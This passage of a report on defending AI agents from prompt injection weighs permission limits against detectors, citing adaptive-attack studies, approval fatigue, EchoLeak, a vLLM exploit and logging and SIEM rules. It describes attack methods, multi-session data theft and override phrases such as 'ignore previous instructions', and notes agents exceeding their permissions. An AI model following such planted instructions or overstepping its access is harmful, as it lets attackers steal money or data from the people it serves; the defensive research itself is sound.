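In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. Google's older system checks the machine and the identities of the agent and its user, and lets the request through. Under Beyond Zero, a policy requires the user to have a relevant work assignment to access secret documents, and this user has none. The user must confirm that the request was intentional and then get approval from the team that owns the document. After the user fails these challenges, a slower investigation leads to containment.

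The deciding rule in this example is simple enough for ordinary code. AI is more useful beforehand, when it labels documents by sensitivity and works out who is assigned to what. A company with incomplete staff records would struggle to copy the design. Some employees will also object to the monitoring, which in one scenario covers an administrator's searches for basic information. Valente and Zalewski present the design as a vision and report no test results. They also call for standards that would link every agent action to a particular agent, user and task.

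In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) points out that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to particular lines of code but cannot do the same for a model, and that a supplier's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. He wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence without being malicious. Companies would establish a model's identity, limit its privileges, keep records and assume from the start that it is compromised. He also wants an authorised person to always be able to stop a model mid-task.

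The comparison with employees arguably understates the need for limits. Fear of dismissal deters most employees from fraud. One gullible employee also makes mistakes in only a few conversations at a time, while a model can make the same mistake in every conversation the retailer has.

Nadella also warns that using one model to supervise another can leave a company with "nested black boxes". The fixed rules in Beyond Zero partly address this problem. But Valente and Zalewski also envisage the reasoning engine dropping some security checks when it rates the risk as low, which is hard to reconcile with Nadella's demand that controls stay outside the model.

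### Lost usefulness

Critics can point to the Progent results, where the defended agent completed far fewer tasks. Strict rules can also backfire. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services conducted with 154 executives. Some teams stopped asking for permission when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval. Agents that the security team doesn't know about have only the limits their users choose.

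Based on the same interviews, AWS recommended requiring human approval at first and giving an agent more freedom as it proves reliable. This suits the retailer, whose assistant has a narrow job and loses little from tight rules, but works less well for a general office assistant, which is useful largely because it can act on whatever arrives by email.

Limits on what an AI system can do remain useful even as models become harder to fool. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models with an automated safety check switched on, but the attacks had been tuned against an older model. Limits also help when nobody is attacking. In an incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full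 administrative control. The automated check caught the mistake, and a rule that the agent can never grant that role would have caught it too.

### Approval by habit

People who approve requests all day stop reading them. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. It also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. But the drop over a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

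Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by agents approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less, though some of this change may reflect justified trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the actions had been approved automatically.

Supporters of approval reply that companies should request it less often and show reviewers more information when they do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those who also saw a one-sentence statement of the actions'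 combined consequence approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The fuller displays also roughly doubled the time per decision, which is practical for a dozen refunds a day but not for hundreds of commands.

Even the best group let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the retailer should count approved refunds towards its daily limit. If it did not, and its staff did as badly as the volunteers with the ordinary prompt, 20 false claims of £200 would cost another £2,200.

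A company can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this approach in some current products. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. The software then has to keep the agent within the approved plan, because people cannot know in advance what the agent will read while carrying it out. Anthropic uses automated approval to reduce the burden on people further, but the automated check is itself a detector that attackers can try to fool. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

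### Harm within the rules

An agent can do damage even if each of its actions, checked alone, breaks no rule. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request breaks the user's instructions because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

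One safeguard is to record which sources an agent used to make each file and compare this history with the user's instructions before the file leaves. In tests with one agent, using this comparison to block suspicious requests reduced harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. However, this safeguard can only enforce restrictions that someone has written down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners had seen agents do more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

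Limits on actions also don't prevent harmful text. If a planted document leads the assistant to tell a customer that a faulty kettle is safe to use, the assistant has called no tool, so the reference monitor has nothing to check. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this problem from its aims. Wrong safety advice could cost the retailer more than any refund.

### Attacks that stay hidden

Containment can keep an attack so small that nobody notices it. With the limits in the table, the fraudsters can take at most £2,000 a day, but over 30 days they could still take £60,000, as much as they could take in one night with only the cap per order. Each refund would be within the rules and look legitimate in the records.

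Supporters reply that the gate is a good place to look for attacks because it handles every request and its records do not depend on the model's account of what happened. Refused requests are useful evidence, and in Beyond Zero, signs of risk can trigger an investigation. Fraudsters who stay under every limit cause no refusals, so the retailer also needs an alert for unusual totals. If the assistant normally refunds £500 a day, an alert at £1,000 would expose the fraudsters on the first night. They could avoid it by taking only £300 a day, but would then need 400 days to collect the £120,000 that an assistant without limits would have lost in one night.

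## How well detectors hold against attackers who adapt

An attacker can adapt to a detector by planting a line of text, checking whether the detector blocks it, and rewording it until it gets through. Most published detection rates come from fixed lists of old attacks, so they measure how well a detector stops people who copy those attacks but not people who develop new ones. Even the benchmark that Shire and Kim released in September 2026 leaves out attackers who learn from the detector's responses.

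A company has a reason to buy more detectors if it expects them to keep working against attackers who adapt; otherwise, it will want to use the money to limit what its AI systems can do.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

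In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed text, scored the results and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. The researchers automated this in three ways. One program adjusted the text using the model's gradients, another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

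| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96–100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
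| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Human attackers did even better than automated ones. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human competitor succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of them shared the work, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75%.

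The four detectors matter most here. This is how they performed when protecting an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
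| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

Nasr and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate for the detectors, though they say it is higher than for the other defences. The last column is the nearest substitute. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. Many of the successful attacks read like routine business notes, as the retailer's crushed-box line does, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real policies.

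The test was harsh in that the attacking program received the detector's confidence score after each try. A customer of the retailer would normally learn only whether a message went through. But anyone can download PromptGuard or the Protect AI detector and read the scores. *Confidently Wrong* describes an automated rewriter that needed only to query the downloaded detector. The rewriter raised the share of attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed from 59% to 99%, and the share that Protect AI's detector missed from 65% to 87%.

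Not every study finds such a collapse. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared several defences on a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%. The gap depends on how hard the attacker tries, so a low figure is hard to interpret.

### The output filter that held

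Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, studied a narrower problem. They put three secrets in a chatbot's system prompt (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code) and built a program to extract them. The program sent ten attacks per round, scored each reply by how much of the prompt it revealed, and used the five highest-scoring attacks to write new ones. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

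| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Whole prompt revealed in round 9 |
| Filter on incoming messages | Major leak in round 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | Major leak in round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Major leak in round 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | Major leak in round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Major leak in round 277 |
| All of these defences together | Only fragments in 500 rounds |
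| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences plus the output filter | No leaks in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary application code. It compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks any reply that contains a piece of it. An attacker can persuade a model to reveal a token, but cannot persuade a text comparison to overlook it. Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations with the filter three times each, at 5,000 attacks per run, and recorded no leaks. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six such runs make 30,000.)

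The design of the test partly guarantees this result. The researchers scored leaks with the same kind of text matching that the filter uses, so a reply that encoded the token or spelled it out letter by letter would have escaped both the filter and the scoring. They acknowledge this, and that they tested only single messages, not longer conversations. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

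Their conclusion that everything except output filtering broke is a little too strong. The combination of defences without the output filter leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and no leak scored above 0.10. Revealing any one of the three secrets word for word would have scored 0.30, so none came out verbatim. That combination included an AI classifier on incoming messages that had failed by round 39 when paired only with a list of forbidden patterns. This is some of the better evidence for layering weak defences, though it comes from one campaign.

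The output filter works because the company can list every secret in advance, which it can't do for harmful actions. A request that pays £200 to an honest customer looks the same as one that pays a fraudster, and the money has gone before the assistant writes any reply for the filter to inspect. Putting the check in ordinary code outside the model still works for actions, and the retailer would do this with its refund rules. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts, which would remove most of the need for the filter.

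### Results from later in 2026

Newer models have become much harder to fool with copied attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected planted instructions from real websites and replayed them against seven models. The instructions succeeded in only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When a program rewrote each failed attack, for up to 64 tries, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Attacks that had to change something, rather than just distort an answer, succeeded less often, at 8% against Sonnet 5.

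In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The agents always tried to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so a model could not resist merely by recognising something dangerous. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and three leading open models in 1% each. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, with a limit of 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every time. An unchanged model that looks safe today may therefore look worse once attackers have better models.

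Most of that study tested models alone, with Google's external defences switched off. In one smaller comparison, the researchers left those defences on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the attack still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

Some detectors have done considerably better. The most impressive result comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Anthropic to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first check that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that uses more. Both evaluate the reply together with the question, which makes coded language easier to spot. Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. On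 a month of real traffic, the system would have refused only 0.05% of requests.

That is strong evidence that detectors can withstand determined people, but detection was easier here than it is for prompt injection in two ways. A detector can recognise detailed weapons instructions from the text alone, whereas a planted refund rule is harmful only because of who wrote it. An attack also counted as a serious weakness only if it worked on more than five of eight target questions, while a fraudster may need to succeed only once. Anthropic also tested its own product, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts using automated tools completely broke an earlier version.

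Other detectors have had smaller successes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks when the attacker knew its design, while an earlier detector that watches only selected layers caught almost none. However, the models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the detector's developers wrote the attack themselves. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack only slightly increased the number of prompt injections its detector missed.

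*WARD* (2026) instead repeatedly retrains a detector on the attacks that have just got past it. This may help. In research on image classifiers, training against attacks worked only when developers kept generating new ones, and Nasr and colleagues blame the failures of several defences on training against fixed examples.

### A million messages and ten attacks

A detector can fail in practice even if nobody adapts to it, because attacks are rare and false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives a million messages a day, ten of which are attacks, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Each day it would catch nine or ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These figures are invented but reasonable. At a strict setting, the small detector that Chen and colleagues trained flagged 0.8% of harmless HTML pages,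 and their published scores imply that it caught about 97% of attacks. In two other text formats it caught roughly 84%, with about the same rate of false alarms.

On an average day, the retailer's detector raises 9.5 true alarms (95% of 10) and about 10,000 false ones (1% of 999,990), so about one alarm in a thousand is real. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate if detection stays at 95%.

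| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 140,000 | 0.007% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

The first row is close to what Chen and colleagues measured when they used GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest general models, as a detector. The third row is the refusal rate of Anthropic's system. The lower rows are optimistic, because a company that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms also catches fewer attacks.

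A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, the retailer would be left with about 100 false alarms and nine true ones. Two detectors with similar training will tend to flag the same harmless messages, so the second should look at something else, such as whether the assistant went on to request a refund.

### Fifty tries

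Suppose a detector stops 95% of attacks, leaving the attacker a 5% chance of success on each try, and that the tries are independent. An attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Real tries are not independent, which probably makes an adaptive attacker more dangerous. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries. If every try had the same chance of success, it should have resisted in about 74% after 320 tries. It resisted in only 66%, which suggests that the attacking agents were learning. Deep and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which long runs of failures ended in a sudden major leak.

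Defenders of detection reply that a system shouldn't allow an attacker 50 tries. If the retailer blocks an account after three alerts, and every failed try causes an alert, the attacker's chance of success with one account falls from 92% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Making 50 tries would then require 17 accounts. Getting those accounts takes money or effort, and they leave records that investigators can connect. Munirathinam built a simple version of this approach into an open-source tool. After ten suspicious messages that each fell just short of the threshold, the tool blocked a later message from the same source that it would otherwise have let through. This only checked that the feature works and did not test it against real attackers.

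Blocking can also shut out honest customers. With a 1% false-alarm rate, one who sends 100 messages has about an 8% chance of triggering at least three alerts. Counting only alerts from the past hour would protect most of these customers, but an attacker could avoid the limit by sending messages more slowly. A gentler response is to disable the refund tool in a suspicious conversation and pass the customer to a person, so that a false alarm causes a delay instead of a ban.

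Blocking accounts also does little against an attacker who practises elsewhere. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the retailer's detector can test hundreds of versions privately and send only one that passes. That version may still fail against the real assistant, because the attacker can't copy its prompt and model exactly. In an indirect attack, the planted line arrives in a document, so the account that triggers the alert may belong to an innocent customer. The retailer would have to block the source of the document instead.

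Detectors do increase the effort an attack takes, but the increase can be small. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard raised the median number of tries from 13 to 46 among attacks that eventually succeeded. That increase matters much more when a person has to write each try and the company reacts to the alerts than when a program writes them and nobody is watching.

Some detectors also stop copied attacks. On an older open model, Llama 3.3, a standard attack succeeded 35% of the time without a detector, 1% with PIGuard and 35% with PromptGuard. The same attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector. A company with a strong recent model may therefore gain little from a detector that recognises only old attacks. It could still gain from a separate check, because models often follow instructions they can detect as malicious. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases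 where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged the page when its only task was to look for attacks.

Combining detectors might make evasion even harder. Munirathinam found that inputs written to evade one detector cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, while a full set of detectors caught all 20 of them. But the attacker had adapted only to the one detector. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

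### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies directly compares an extra detector with a tighter limit. A fair comparison would test four versions of the same agent: undefended, with detectors, with limits, and with both. The attackers would know each design, have the same budget, and try to cause real losses, such as false refunds. The defenders could block accounts and sources of documents, as they would in practice. Researchers would set the false-alarm rate in advance, using ordinary company traffic, and measure the money lost and the legitimate tasks completed.

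Narisetty and colleagues have already specified much of the half that concerns limits. Their protocol runs optimised attacks against systems such as Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. The attacker knows the rules and may try to fake the labels on untrusted data or talk people into approving bad requests. Much of the current confidence in the limits would be justified if they hold. If they fail as the earlier defences did, their reported success rates have not been measuring security. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the outcome was not known.

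The choice of tasks could determine the result. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because untrusted text had no influence on the agent's plan in most of the chosen scenarios, so attacks were bound to fail. Limits would easily outperform detection on such tasks. The comparison needs many tasks like refunds, in which a stranger's message is supposed to affect what the agent does. If the agent with both defences lost far less money on those tasks than the agent with limits alone, it would make sense to spend the next part of the budget on detection. If the losses were about the same, a company could keep a cheap detector for its alerts and spend the rest on limits.

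The retailer can run a small version of this test on a copy of its assistant, with fake orders and an automated attacker. The attack should run for several hundred rounds, because in the tests by Deep and colleagues, the chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt had leaked only a fragment after 25 rounds but leaked nearly everything in round 277.

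## Whether security teams can see and handle attacks on AI systems

A company's security operations centre (SOC) can stop an attack on an AI system only if a record of it reaches the team and an analyst recognises what it means. Both depend on where the attack enters. An AI office assistant, a program that runs AI models and an AI company's business software each had a serious security failure in 2025 or 2026. Only the office assistant's failure clearly needed detection made for AI.

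### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. EchoLeak was a flaw that let an outsider steal data from it with a single email. Its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. The attack would go like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents.
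3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts private data into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser contacts that address to load an image, and the attacker receives the data.

EchoLeak required no click from the user, unlike the link-based data theft that Willison (2025) notes was already possible in about a dozen other products. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack email also got past Microsoft's own classifier for planted instructions.

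A mail filter had little to detect because the email was ordinary text. The best signal was a stranger's email entering the prompt, followed by an answer that included an outside web address containing internal text. Microsoft's servers handled both steps, so a customer would mostly have seen an email arrive and a browser load an image, with nothing to connect them.

EchoLeak was a research finding that Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that there was no evidence that attackers had used it and that customers did not need to do anything. Customers had few ways to check for themselves whether attackers had used it.

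### vLLM: a flaw in the server

vLLM is an open-source program that companies use to run language models on their own machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database from February 2026, describes how an attacker could take over a vLLM server by combining two flaws. When someone sent an invalid image, the server returned an error message that included a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that attackers don't know where to aim, and the leaked address cut the possible positions from about 4 billion to about eight. A separate flaw in an image decoder then let the attacker run commands.

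This attack doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and ordinary controls should catch it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) is an entry in a database for dependency scanners, a kind of vulnerability scanner. A company could update vLLM to version 0.14.1, which fixes the problem, and keep the server off the public internet, since a default installation doesn't require a login. Endpoint detection would have a good chance of flagging vLLM if it started running system commands. If the attacker guessed wrong about memory, the server would probably crash and leave a trace in its logs.

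The most likely failure is an incomplete software inventory. If a data scientist installed vLLM on a machine that the security team doesn't scan, nobody will connect a published vLLM flaw to that machine. Speed also matters, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

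MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) recorded no exploitation as of 3 February, the day after publication, so the case is a reported flaw rather than a known attack, though one day is too short to show much.

### Anthropic: a way in through business software

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents used third-party software for sales, HR and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model parameters.

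Cathedral carried out the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, although Anthropic says the start-up did not disclose all of its testing. The access was real, but the people behind it were researchers. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It is unclear from this account how much the monitoring missed.

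Although the intruder was an AI system, it targeted the kind of software every large company buys, so access reviews, supplier patches and alerts for unusual logins or downloads are the right controls. However, a weekly log review is much less useful against attackers who need only 12 hours.

| Case | Where it entered | Possible signal | Who could see it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieved | Private text in an outside address | Mostly Microsoft | AI-specific detection |
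| vLLM | A request to the model server | Old version, crashes, unexpected commands | The company running the server | Scanning and patching |
| Anthropic | Third-party business software | Unusual logins and downloads | Anthropic and its software suppliers | Access management and monitoring |

Three cases can't show how common each kind of attack is, but they suggest that a SOC should add AI servers and their suppliers to its existing monitoring before it buys anything new, because its current tools can already monitor them. For cases like EchoLeak, it needs records that most companies do not yet collect.

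### What to log

For the retailer's support assistant, an analyst investigating a refund would need at least these records:

| Record | What the retailer keeps | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The customer's message and the version of the system prompt | To reconstruct what the model received |
| Retrieved sources | The name, version and hash of each document | To trace the crushed-box line to the returns policy and its editor |
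| Model version | The exact version that the supplier reports | To distinguish an attack from a change in the model |
| Tool calls | Each call with its arguments and result, in order | To notice that no order lookup came before the refund |
| Identity | The customer, the assistant's credential and any approver | To separate the customer's actions from the assistant's |
| Outcome | Whether the program paid, refused or held the refund | To count the loss and reverse it |

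Every record also needs a time and a shared identifier. Without the identifier, the analyst has to match entries in the gateway's log with those in the payment system's log by time alone.

Many agent logs lack the information needed to audit an agent's actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that checked existing agent logs against security rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so they could be used to flag risky types of action but not to check whether someone had approved them first. The paper also cites a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, on which the best of three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

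Logging prompts and tool calls is not enough for a long-running agent, because the agent's software keeps rewriting what the model reads. It summarizes old conversation, saves notes to memory and reloads them later. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia describe, summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's restrictions. If an agent emails a file after its user told it not to, a log of tool calls contains the email but not the point at which the restriction was dropped from the summary. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording every time information moves into the prompt, a summary, memory or another agent, or leaves through an action. In their test on 240 agent runs with deliberate faults, these records revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone missed.

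The records also have to survive an attacker who wants to erase them. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before:

hash of record *n* = *H*(content of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If someone changes record 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 51. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The program around the model should write the records, and the agent should have no permission to change them. A model's explanation of why it acted is weak evidence because it may misstate what the model read.

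### A common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for sending telemetry from software to monitoring tools. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to things like the model, the tool and the conversation, so that a SIEM can use records from several products without translating each one. A refund record from the support assistant might look like this:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T01:14:22Z",
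  "trace_id": "7c1e...",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "issue_refund",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "c-88213",
  "retailer.model_version": "support-2026-11",
  "retailer.customer": "91ab...",
  "retailer.sources": ["returns-policy-v42"],
  "retailer.order_checked": false,
  "retailer.amount_gbp": 400,
  "retailer.outcome": "paid"
}
```

The names that start with "gen_ai" come from the conventions, and the retailer added the rest. The shared trace identifier links this record to the prompt, the document search and the payment. The retailer's program, not the model, sets "order_checked" by looking for a successful order lookup earlier in the conversation.

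A common format helps only while everyone uses the same version. In 2025 the conventions renamed the field for a model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". A SIEM rule that searches for the old name stops matching after an update, without any error. The field names also don't indicate which events are dangerous, and the company will always have to add details that matter to its business, such as whether the assistant checked the order.

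### Privacy and storage

OpenTelemetry's conventions advise against recording the text of prompts and replies by default, because it often contains personal information. Customers give a support assistant their addresses, for example, and sometimes describe injuries from a faulty product. But an analyst who has only the metadata can't read instructions an attacker has planted in that text.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping identifiers in the main log as keyed hashes and putting the full text in a separate store with encryption or strict access limits. Keyed hashes are computed with a secret key, so someone who stole the log but not the key couldn't hash every possible order number and look for matches. An analyst would open the full text only during an investigation, and the retailer could delete most of it after a few weeks.

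The arrangement also saves money, since SIEM suppliers often charge by the volume of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant receives a million messages a day, calls the model three times for each and sends 20 kilobytes of text with each call. Storing all the text would take 60 gigabytes a day, or about 22 terabytes a year, while storing a one-kilobyte record of each call would take 3 gigabytes a day. Most of the text is likely to be the same system prompt and policy documents repeated, which the retailer can store once and refer to by hash.

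A company that uses a hosted model may also want its supplier to retain none of its data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). A supplier that retains no conversations probably can't help much with reconstructing one, so customers who choose such a service should keep their own records.

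### From a test attack to an alert rule

A SIEM doesn't raise an alert about a refund until someone writes a rule for it. Maiorano (2026), in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, automates part of that work:

1. A simulator sends 17 test attacks, each with a permanent identifier, to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot.
2. If an attack works, the simulator records a finding with the type of attack, such as prompt injection.
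3. A program looks up that type in a library of 23 templates and fills in the matching one.
4. The program writes the rule in Sigma, a format that other tools can translate for most SIEMs.
5. When the rule raises an alert, a reference in it leads the analyst back to the original test attack.

The same finding always produces the same rule, so staff can review and approve rules as they would code. This is a useful way to pass testers' findings to the SOC. Maiorano estimates that writing a rule by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes and writing a template takes two to four hours, so it would take four to eight findings for a template to save as much time as it took to write. Nobody has timed analysts to check this.

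Generating a rule is easier than generating one that works. Maiorano tested the rules for prompt injection and jailbreaks on two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Rules and where they ran | Test | Prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only, test program | AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Keywords and patterns, test program | AdvBench | 30 of 50 |
| Keywords and patterns, live SIEM | AdvBench | 15 of 50 |
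| Keywords and patterns, live SIEM | HarmBench | 7 of 50 |
| Keywords and patterns, live SIEM | Harmless prompts | 2 of 26 |

The first rules matched known jailbreak phrases such as "DAN mode", which none of the AdvBench requests contained. After the rules failed on AdvBench, Maiorano added words like "malware" and "phishing", and patterns that match a verb such as "create" near a harmful object. The HarmBench result is therefore probably the fairer estimate of how the rules would do on new attacks. Both collections consist mostly of people openly asking for something harmful, whereas the crushed-box line contains no harmful words, so neither version of the rules would be likely to catch it.

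Rules that match more words also raise more false alarms. In the test program, the new rules flagged a request to explain phishing for staff training. The live false-alarm rate of 7.7% would overwhelm a busy SOC, though Maiorano deliberately chose the 26 prompts to be confusing.

Moving the rules into a real SIEM halved detection on AdvBench. The SIEM did not support the word-boundary symbol, and its matching was case-sensitive, so a rule for "ignore previous instructions" missed "Ignore Previous Instructions". Eight rules for ordinary web attacks stopped matching anything, which a false-alarm test would not reveal, since they raised no alarms on 50 harmless requests. The retailer should replay a known attack through every new rule after installing it, because even a working rule produces no alerts when there is no attack.

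A rule about the assistant's actions avoids most of these problems. Using the record above, the retailer could write this in Sigma:

```yaml
title: Refund paid without an order check
logsource:
  product: support-assistant
  category: tool_call
detection:
  selection:
    gen_ai.tool.name: issue_refund
    retailer.order_checked: false
    retailer.outcome: paid
  condition: selection
level: high
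```

The rule catches the crushed-box attack however the attacker words it. If a reference monitor already refuses these refunds, the rule should look for "refused" instead, so that the SOC still learns of the attack. The rule misses refunds that follow every step but are based on a lie. An alert for unusual totals would help catch those, but Maiorano's templates don't yet produce rules that count events or follow a sequence.

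### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can split an attack across several conversations so that none of them looks suspicious alone. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example with six sessions, in which each request could be part of somebody's job. A user first asks an agent which data it can reach and what the configuration files contain. In later sessions, the user has the agent read a database file, summarise it, encode the summary and send the result to an outside address for "monitoring".

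The paper, published in April 2026, tests whether a language model can find such attacks. Its benchmark has 26 attacks of different types, each mixed with harmless sessions, and 28 harmless scenarios, half of them designed to resemble attacks. Azarafrooz gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the messages in three ways: one session at a time, as a whole log in order, or as a shortlist of up to 50 entries that a ranking program rated most surprising.

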